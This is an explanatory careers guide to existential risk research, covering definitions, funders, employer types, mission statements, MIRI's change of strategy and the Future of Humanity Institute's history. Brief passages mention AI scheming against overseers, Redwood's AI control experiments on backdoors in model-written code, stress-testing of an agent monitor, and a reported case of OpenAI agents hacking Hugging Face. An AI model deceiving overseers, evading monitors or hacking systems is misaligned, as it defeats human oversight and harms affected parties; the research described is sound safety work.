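# Careers in Existential Risk Research: The Institutions, Their Missions and How They Recruit

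## What existential risk research is and who employs people to do it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's future, and of ways to make those events less likely. Its subjects include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. A few hundred organisations employ people to do this research, including university centres, charities, government bodies and teams inside AI companies.

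### Two definitions, two test cases

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Every existential risk is therefore a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would not be existential.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), and kept the term for outcomes at the top of both scales: those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide disaster from which people could recover is merely "endurable" in this scheme, however horrible. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention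 as Global Priority*, later distinguished four classes of existential risk:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain).
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
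- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good.

The broader term, global catastrophic risk, is defined more loosely. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) applied it to anything that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" and acknowledged that this was imprecise. They counted a pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, but not an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, and deliberately left the range between vague. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) set a much higher threshold: the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or something of comparable impact, as quoted by the news site ScienceAlert.

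A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would pass the 2008 threshold eighty times over and just meet the 2016 one. It would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. There is some precedent for such a recovery, since the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six people on Earth, according to HuffPost. Neither struck a world that depended on global supply chains, however, which weakens the precedent. If the survivors instead fell back to subsistence and advanced civilisation never re-emerged, the outcome would be different. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, counts a case of that kind as existential. The distinction depends on whether humanity recovers, since the number of deaths can be the same in both cases.

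Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because the death of the last 1% also prevents all the history that would have followed. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

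The other test case is a tyranny that rules the whole world and kills few people. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable. A permanent regime is classed differently, and Greaves counts as existential a totalitarian takeover that lasts for ever and leaves most future people living badly. A tyranny that falls after two centuries would be catastrophic but not existential. Greaves points out the difficulty that nobody living under it could know that it would fall. One solution is to define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. A takeover that looked very likely to be permanent would then count as existential at once.

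Some definitions of existential risk exclude tyranny. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*), so a permanent tyranny could count as a global catastrophe under that law but not as an existential one. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts Bostrom's definition with a species-survival wording that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge has also used on its website. A political scientist who studies how dictatorships entrench themselves is therefore working on existential risk by Bostrom's definition but not by Congress's.

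### How the field formed

Fear of human extinction is much older than the field. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn about nuclear weapons. After 2000, a small group of academics began to study different dangers as one subject.

- 2002: Bostrom, then at Yale, published "Existential Risks" and remarked on how little systematic work anyone had done.
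- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford, with Bostrom as director.
- 2008: Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which, by the count of its Oxford Martin School page, 25 experts covered dangers from natural catastrophes to totalitarianism.
- 2012: The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, began to fund AI safety, seven years before ChatGPT.
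- 2019: Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy group with an initial emphasis on AI, with $55 million from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy.
- 2022: Congress ordered a government assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a new report every ten years.
- 2023: The British government set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.
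- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closed.

In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic argued that very different catastrophic risks belong in one field of study, partly because some of them do harm in similar ways. A large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and change the climate, and in many disasters much of the damage comes from the breakdown of social order afterwards. They also warned that people who study one danger at a time may fixate on whichever has caught the public imagination, or back a precaution that makes another danger worse.

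Most groups today specialise in one risk. AI groups test models and work on policy. Biosecurity groups work on detecting and containing outbreaks, and nuclear groups work on arsenals and how crises escalate. Some of these groups existed before the general field had a name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, was founded in 2000, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001. The field therefore grew partly out of Bostrom's paper and partly by bringing in people who were already working on a particular risk.

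### Effective altruism, longtermism and the main funders

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruists typically compare whole causes before comparing charities. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, describes three tests for a cause: importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress new funding could bring). Extinction risks do well on importance and have usually done well on neglectedness, which helps explain why a movement initially best known for its work on global poverty became a large source of the field's staff and money.

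Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Many longtermists rely on a calculation by Bostrom. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

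The sum depends on two assumptions that Bostrom states openly, that the value of lives adds up and that a possible future life counts as much as a current one. Many philosophers reject one or the other. Greaves points out that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on a "person-affecting" view (roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody), or on a view that gives reducing suffering much higher priority than increasing happiness. But the case for the work need not rest on longtermism. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he warned that such numbers rest heavily on subjective judgement. Even a small fraction of that risk would matter to people now alive.

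Three private sources of money come up again and again.

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it changed its name in November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion directed in 2025 alone, though that total includes global health, farm animals and other causes. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of its grantmaking in those two areas, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing people, money and organisations into the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says they were on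 track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Commitments to biosecurity were $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Some of these grants pay out over two or three years, so the figures overstate what grantees can spend in any one year.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, donates largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 round, according to an announcement on the grant-listing site Granted AI. Coefficient Giving's planned AI commitments for the same year are at least 25 times as large.

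The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, both makes grants and employs advocates to campaign for policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. Its biggest donors include Tallinn, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin.

### Kinds of employer

Seven kinds of organisation hire people for this work. The table gives the usual arrangement for each; individual employers depart from it.

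| Employer | Who pays | Who sets the questions | What counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) | Foundations, donors, research councils, sometimes the university | Academics, within the terms of their grants | Papers, books, trained students |
| Independent research institute (Redwood Research, Epoch AI) | Mostly foundations and private donors | The institute's leaders, often in discussion with funders | Papers, software, datasets, tests of AI models |
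| Think tank (RAND, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | Foundations and government contracts | Senior staff, or the agency that commissions the work | Reports and briefings that officials use |
| Government institute (UK AI Security Institute) | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials | Tests, technical advice, standards |
| Safety team in an AI company (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) | The company, from investment and sales | Company management and team leads | Tests before release, safeguards in products, some published research |
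| Training programme (MATS, BlueDot Impact) | Mostly foundations | Programme staff and mentors | People who go on to work in the field |
| Grantmaker (Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund) | Wealthy donors | Donors and programme staff | Grants and new organisations |

A researcher's freedom depends heavily on the type of funding. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records that the institute received $11.5 million over two years for general support, which leaves the choice of topics largely to the institute. A call for proposals leaves less choice. In one on AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI), which Longterm Wiki archives, Coefficient Giving named six subject areas and asked applicants to propose work within them.

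Government-commissioned research can be even more narrowly defined. The 2022 Act listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies as examples of the threats it covered. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote an assessment in response. Academics at a university centre might have started from a different list.

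Funders can also create new employers and expand existing ones. Coefficient Giving, which describes creating missing organisations as part of its job, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Its staff also encouraged existing grantees to propose bigger plans, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Job-seekers may therefore find dozens of vacancies at an employer that did not exist a year earlier.

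Company safety teams differ from others in the field because they are paid by the business whose products they examine. Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy should fund safety work because competition rewards companies immediately for more capable AI, while the risks are distant and fall mostly on other people. This argument supports Coefficient Giving's own role as a funder, but the incentive it describes is real. The funder now wants company staff to leave and start their own projects, and has opened a scheme called Project Tailwind to pay for them.

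### Four terms from the job market

A postdoc (postdoctoral researcher) has finished a doctorate and holds a temporary research job, commonly for two or three years, before competing for a permanent academic one. Many work on a senior academic's project, but some bring their own.

Most postdocs are fixed-term jobs, which end on a set date unless the employer renews them. This is usually because the grant that funds the job runs for a limited time. An institute with two years of funding cannot safely promise a researcher five years of work, even if it hopes to keep them that long.

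In existential risk research, a fellowship is a paid, fixed-length research placement with a mentor, and it is often the first step into the field. Universities also give the title "fellow" to senior staff, so the length and seniority stated in a job advertisement are a better guide to the role than the title.

In a work test, applicants complete a sample of the job's tasks and employers score the results. An applicant to a think tank might have two hours to turn a technical paper into a one-page memo for a minister, while an engineer might debug an experiment.

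### Where the evidence comes from

Each kind of evidence about these careers has limits. Mission statements record what an organisation's leaders want outsiders to think it is for. The histories of the Oxford and Cambridge centres are much more detailed but cover only those two institutions. Headcounts depend on whom the counter includes. Job advertisements describe the candidates employers ask for, who may differ from the people they hire. Admission records are better evidence of whom programmes choose, but not every programme publishes them, and surveys of people who got in leave out everyone who didn't. Interviews can explain why an employer turned down a strong candidate, but they rely on what interested parties choose to tell. Critical studies examine who is missing from the field and how funders shape the work, though the people who write them have commitments too.

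These sources are most useful when compared with one another. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The writer is trying to hire, and readers can compare the claim with the number of applicants the training programmes turn away.

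## Mission statements: what each organisation says it studies

Most organisations in the field explain their purpose in a sentence or two on a web page. Nearly all of them promise to reduce some catastrophic risk, which makes them look more alike than they are. They differ in which risks they cover, what kind of question their staff try to answer, what the staff produce, and who they hope will use it.

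Organisations also differ in the kind of question they ask, which is the easiest difference to miss. People who work on nuclear risk, for example, ask such different questions that few of them could do one another's jobs. Some estimate how likely a nuclear war is. Baum (2026), the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists among his papers a model of how a false alarm could set off a war between the United States and Russia. Others look for ways to prevent such a war, or study how survivors would eat if smoke blocked the sun for years. Foundation staff decide whether the next grant should go to work on nuclear war or on pandemics.

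The table shows each organisation's main emphasis as of late 2026. Most do some work outside it.

| Organisation | Risks | Main question | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | All global catastrophic risks | How likely; what to prioritise | Papers, reports, commentary | Scholars, officials, citizens |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Environmental collapse, weapons, military AI, asteroids | How to prevent, through global governance | Reports, meetings, advocacy | Policymakers, opinion leaders |
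| Redwood Research | AI systems that act against their developers | How to prevent | Experiments, papers, advice | AI companies, governments |
| METR | AI systems that can do dangerous work unaided | How likely | Tests, measurements, investigations | AI companies, governments, the public |
| Apollo Research | AI systems that deceive their overseers | How likely; how to prevent | Tests, papers | AI companies, governments |
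| Centre for the Governance of AI | Advanced AI | How to prevent | Research, trained people | Government, industry, civil society |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Advanced AI, especially national security | How to prevent | Policy reports, fellowships | Mostly US officials |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | AI, biological threats, weak crisis planning | How to prevent; how to survive | Policy research, direct advice | Mostly UK officials |
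| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Epidemics and biological attacks | How to prevent; how to survive | Research, pandemic exercises | Health and security officials |
| SecureBio | Pandemics, especially engineered ones | How to prevent; how to detect early | Monitoring systems, tests of AI models | Health agencies, AI companies |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Nuclear and biological threats | How to prevent | Policy proposals, international projects | Governments, industry |
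| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Nuclear war, climate change, biosecurity, AI | How likely; how to prevent | Articles, the Doomsday Clock | The public, policymakers, scientists |
| ALLFED | Sudden loss of the world's food supply | How to survive | Papers, response plans | Governments, food and aid agencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it | How likely; how to prevent | Tests, technical research | Ministers, officials, AI companies |
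| Safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Harm from the company's own models | How to prevent | Tests, safeguards, papers | Company managers, then regulators and users |

### Organisations that cover several risks

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, in 2011 after they met at a conference on risk analysis. GCRI describes its mission as developing "the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats". Its main project is an "integrated assessment", which puts every global catastrophic risk into one framework. The aim is to estimate the total risk and find which parts are most worrying, according to *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, CSER's notice for a talk at the Cambridge centre.

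Baum's 2019 paper on asteroids shows why it helps to study the risks together. A government could use nuclear explosives to knock an approaching asteroid off course, but having to keep the explosives ready might raise the risk of war. An asteroid specialist could say how well the method works, but it takes somebody who studies both risks to judge whether the programme makes the world safer overall.

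The Global Challenges Foundation, in Stockholm, covers a similar range of dangers but concentrates on the institutions that are supposed to manage them. According to its *About* page, its mission is to help bring about changes in global governance that would reduce catastrophic risks. Its staff therefore work mainly on bringing policymakers and researchers together and arguing for reform. A treaty specialist would probably fit in more easily there than a statistician.

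Even organisations that work on several risks differ in which ones they cover. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Foundation's latest report (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. It omits natural pandemics and the possibility that people lose control of AI outside the armed forces. The Future of Life Institute lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as its focus areas, but its home page is mostly about AI. An applicant who works on asteroids or biodiversity would therefore fit in at the Foundation but not at the Institute.

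### Organisations that specialise

Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research all work on technical AI safety but have different concerns. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do without human help, so that developers and governments can see when a system becomes able to cause serious harm. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who oversee it.

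Researchers at Redwood Research assume that a system may already be scheming and ask how its developer could still use it safely, an approach they call AI control. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes an experiment in which they used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stand-in for a deceptive model and tested ways of catching backdoors (hidden flaws that would let an attacker in) in the code it wrote. They also advise Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and worked with the UK AI Security Institute on how a developer could argue that a model cannot get round its controls.

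In practice, the work of these groups overlaps. In August 2026 two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist published an investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One employee from each organisation also spent three weeks stress-testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Neither job is an obvious part of a research mandate, and both require people who can work under pressure inside a company's systems.

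The AI policy institutes differ most in their audience. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out to help decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists expertise ranging from risk management and regulation to economics and US-China relations. GovAI counts trained people as part of its output, and its former staff and fellows now work in governments, AI companies and universities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy works closer to day-to-day policy, mostly in Washington, and has a strong interest in national security. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes the centre as a British think tank that does research and advises officials directly on AI, biosecurity and how government manages risk in general.

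Forethought, a nonprofit research group, comes closer to asking what the field should work on next. Its staff study how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the group asked for $3.9 million to continue work on AI-enabled coups, start on topics such as digital rights and space governance, and bring more people into these areas. Such subjects are still unusual. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on who funds this work, finds that philanthropy is unusually concentrated on technical problems and focuses less on social ones.

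In biosecurity, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, part of a school of public health, aims to protect people from epidemics and other disasters. Its staff do research and run exercises in which officials rehearse their response to a pandemic. SecureBio is more of an engineering organisation. It develops ways to detect new pathogens early, for example by sequencing genetic material from wastewater, and tests how well AI models answer questions about dangerous biology. An epidemiologist could work at either, but a software engineer would probably find more to do at SecureBio.

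Both of the older nuclear organisations have taken on other risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has a large biological programme which, according to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, works on screening DNA orders and strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began with nuclear weapons alone but, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, now covers all human-caused threats to existence, including climate change, biosecurity and AI. The *Bulletin* is a media outlet with more than 500,000 website readers a month, so it mainly needs editors and writers who understand the science.

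ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, is the clearest example of an organisation that works on surviving catastrophes. Its researchers study how to feed everyone if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption dimmed the sun, or if a collapse of electricity and industry left farmers without fuel and fertiliser. Possible answers include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops and protein produced by microbes. Agricultural scientists and chemical engineers can therefore work on existential risk without knowing much about how wars start.

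The UK AI Security Institute exists to give government a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities and study whether safeguards work. Ministers decide its scope. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI companies' missions are about building AI, with safety as a condition. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and Anthropic's is to help the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI. Safety researchers at all three work with colleagues who are developing products. They have access to the newest models and may be able to change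 them before release, but managers can overrule their advice.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a mandate that moved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, says it does research and outreach "intended to help prevent human extinction from the development of artificial superintelligence". Its leaders want all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. MIRI used to look mainly for mathematicians, but it now recruits writers, policy researchers and people who know journalists.

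MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. From 2013 its researchers concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices. They began a second, more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this second programme had "largely failed".

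The official wording followed these changes unevenly. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that tax filings gave the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006, so the same phrase covered both the early rush to build AI and the first years of worry about it. A later mission, quoted in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave mathematicians an obvious reason to apply. It was to create "formal tools" for designing and analysing general-purpose AI, so that such systems would be safer.

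MIRI's latest change came in 2023, when its leaders put policy and communications ahead of research. They wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They thought this plan very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other they knew of. They had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had proved more willing to discuss extinction than the leaders had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years.

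In a footnote to MIRI's strategy update, one staff member disagreed, arguing that research would remain the organisation's real advantage in the medium and long term. That person wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought strong evidence would persuade government scientists and company leaders more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would.

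Some researchers lost their jobs because of the change. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. A reader objected that a halt to AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to solve the problem. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in this line of research to keep funding it, though they still supported some alignment work. This answers part of the objection, since an organisation can want research done without housing it, but the employee did not say who would pay for it instead.

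That was an immediate problem for the researchers. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written by a former member of the team, reports that its author still had no job or grant more than a month later. Discussions about the decision, and then applications, had taken up much of the author's research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI meanwhile expanded its communications team. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes three hires in early 2024, a communications generalist and two writers, one of whom was Howe. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, also moved to the team. By the end of 2025 it had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI (2025) hoped to add between two and eight people within three months. It needed someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments worked, and someone to manage relationships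 with journalists and allied groups.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team needs a different mix of people: those with policy experience, writers who can make dense technical material readable, and independent researchers. *Announcing*, MIRI's call for research fellows, includes topics such as how governments could monitor AI chip production, which suits an engineer, and what legal powers a US president has to halt AI development, which suits a lawyer. Someone who could have contributed to agent foundations might do well on the chip topic, but would be starting again in a new subject.

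MIRI's leaders did not know whether donors would support the new strategy. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) warned that it would have to scale back its plans if money proved harder to find. The first public test, a fundraiser in December 2025, had mixed results. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, against a target of $6 million. Many earlier supporters accepted the change, since returning donors gave 62% of the direct donations.

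MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the organisation then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. MIRI said it could now hire with much more confidence. But these two donors had provided about four-fifths of the $16.3 million total, so its plans depended heavily on their private decisions.

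The campaign was still going in September 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and asking readers to pass them on.

### One threat, four research questions

If AI systems became good enough to help someone design a dangerous pathogen, almost every organisation in the table could justify working on the problem, but their staff would ask different questions about it.

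Researchers at a multi-risk centre would ask how much the threat adds to the total risk of catastrophe, and whether it deserves money that could otherwise go to work on nuclear war or climate change. They would also look for side effects. For example, strict limits on AI tools for biology might slow vaccine developers as well as attackers. Baum warns of conflicts like this in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). The researchers would produce a comparison with wide margins of error for a funder or government planner. The work needs people who are comfortable with probability and willing to read outside their own subject.

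A biosecurity group would start by assuming that somebody will eventually try to cause an outbreak. It would ask where others could stop the attempt and how they could contain the outbreak if they failed. Its staff might study whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders properly, how soon routine monitoring would detect an unfamiliar disease, or how many masks and vaccines a country should be able to make quickly. Much of this work would also help against a natural pandemic. The typical researcher is a biologist, epidemiologist or public health specialist.

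A policy institute asks whether the law should require developers to test for this ability before they release a model, what result should oblige them to hold it back, and who would check. A rule for American companies does not cover a model from another country, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The staff would probably include lawyers, political scientists and former officials, and they would write for people who have to draft bills or negotiate agreements.

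A government tester examines one model at a time, often with a release date approaching. Testers mainly want to know how much the model helps a person with little training, compared with a search engine and a textbook. They can give the same harmless stand-in task to two groups of people, only one of which has the model, and compare the results. They also need to know whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. The work requires biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer and engineers who can run the tests. Officials may keep the details secret.

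The answers depend on one another. If a tester finds that a model gives beginners little help, the biosecurity group still does not know how far a pathogen would spread, and the policy institute still has to plan for the next model. The multi-risk centre needs estimates from the others to make its comparison. The organisations' work also overlaps. SecureBio, whose purpose is to prevent pandemics, also tests AI models. A virologist who wants to work on this threat could therefore apply to a biosecurity charity, a government institute or an AI company, and would do noticeably different work at each.

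### What mission statements leave out

A mission statement doesn't show how staff spend their time. MIRI describes its work as research and outreach, which could mean almost any mixture of the two. Its budget is more informative. The middle estimate for 2026 was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. But the part that pays for people was $2.1 million for research and $2.0 million for outreach, so the two probably employ similar amounts of labour. MIRI also counts most of its governance work as research, so a technical researcher who saw only that word could easily misjudge the job.

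Few organisations publish even that much. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), a reader asked for a concrete list of outputs and budgets for the past several years. An employee replied that MIRI publishes some lists and some budgets in some years, and prefers to keep the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one. That may be a reasonable way to run an experimental organisation, but it makes it hard for applicants to find out what the last few people in a role did.

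Charity directories do not necessarily provide an independent check on mission statements. For instance, Charity Navigator's entry *Redwood Research Group Inc* closely follows Redwood's own description of itself.

The breadth of a mission is also a poor guide to the size of the organisation. GCRI aims to address the full range of global catastrophic risks, but by the end of 2024 Baum was the only member of its core team, which had never had more than five. Barrett had left for a job in the US Department of Homeland Security. Baum took responsibility for GCRI's small size, and wrote that most of the demand was for work on single risks. An applicant drawn to GCRI's broad mission would have found almost no posts there. People could still get involved through its advising, which reached 23 people that year, or its fellowship programme, which had three places.

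An organisation's work can also change while its stated mission stays the same. GCRI's *February Newsletter* describes how the organisation began with the aim of leading a large community of people concerned about catastrophic risk, and turned more towards research after about three years. Its five publications in 2024 ranged from the origins of COVID-19 to the philosophy of diversity. Since 2025 Baum has written mainly about democracy. He now thinks that experts like him have helped to cut ordinary citizens out of policy by giving neutral advice directly to officials, and he wants experts to support public campaigns instead. Readers would not have predicted this change in audience from GCRI's older mission page, which commits it to connecting scholars with professionals.

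At OpenAI the changes were in the teams. In 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to solve the alignment problem within four years. It disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Several more researchers and the co-founder John Schulman left that summer. Leike had fallen out with the company and gave only his side, but he described the resources his team had, which no outsider could have learned from OpenAI's mission statement.

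In September 2024 OpenAI created another group, the mission alignment team, to promote the company's mission. It later disbanded that team too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's seven employees moved to other teams, where some may have continued similar work, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

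## Case history: the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy, is one of the few organisations in the field to have left a full account of how it chose its staff, spent its money and came to an end. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with enough money for three years, and it lasted until April 2024. Dozens of its former staff now work in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, so its hiring methods have affected the field well beyond Oxford.

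The main source is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a memoir by a researcher who arrived in January 2006 and stayed to the end. The best outside check is *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter by the journalist Tom Ough from a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes. It draws on interviews with Bostrom, Sandberg and many of their colleagues. Ough's magazine version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, adds some details.

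Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. It is good evidence for dates, grants and the wording of old web pages, since he links to archived copies, and it is fairly believable where he admits mistakes. It is much weaker on the faculty's motives, because he saw that dispute from one side. The history of one institute also cannot prove that its hiring methods caused its successes. We cannot compare FHI with an otherwise identical institute that hired in the ordinary way, and the report has no figures on unsuccessful applicants.

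Ough's work fills only some of these gaps. Most of the people he interviewed were FHI staff or sympathisers. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined an interview, and the university answered a detailed set of questions with a short general statement. The magazine discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was FHI's biggest donor.

### Three researchers and a three-year grant

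Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he learned that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote books about the future, planned to fund research there. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, which Ough describes as its largest gift up to then. A small part paid for FHI. Bostrom hired three researchers, who were the only other salaried research staff for the first few years.

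Martin's funding was limited, so the team also took grants for particular topics. Its first big project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of an EU programme on the ethics of human enhancement (using drugs, devices or genetics to improve people's abilities). Sandberg says that the researchers wrote what the grant required and spent the rest of their time on questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, though Sandberg concedes that the team may have written a fair number of them mainly to satisfy funders.

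Dependence on these grants could make the institute's position worse. Sandberg quotes an old online comment from a team member who complained that the lack of unrestricted money forced the team to "chase academic funding pots". The team member feared that private donors would see the less relevant work that resulted and decide not to give.

One such project came from Amlin, a reinsurance company (one that insures insurers). The whole industry relied on a few catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in them could make many firms fail at once. The researchers developed a way to score this risk, but Sandberg thought the subject "was not a natural fit", and the team later handed it to another Oxford group.

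The table shows the main grants in Sandberg's report for which he gives a sum.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.2m | Effects of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Shared risk models in insurance |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI research |
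| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | Institute's own priorities |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | Institute's own priorities |
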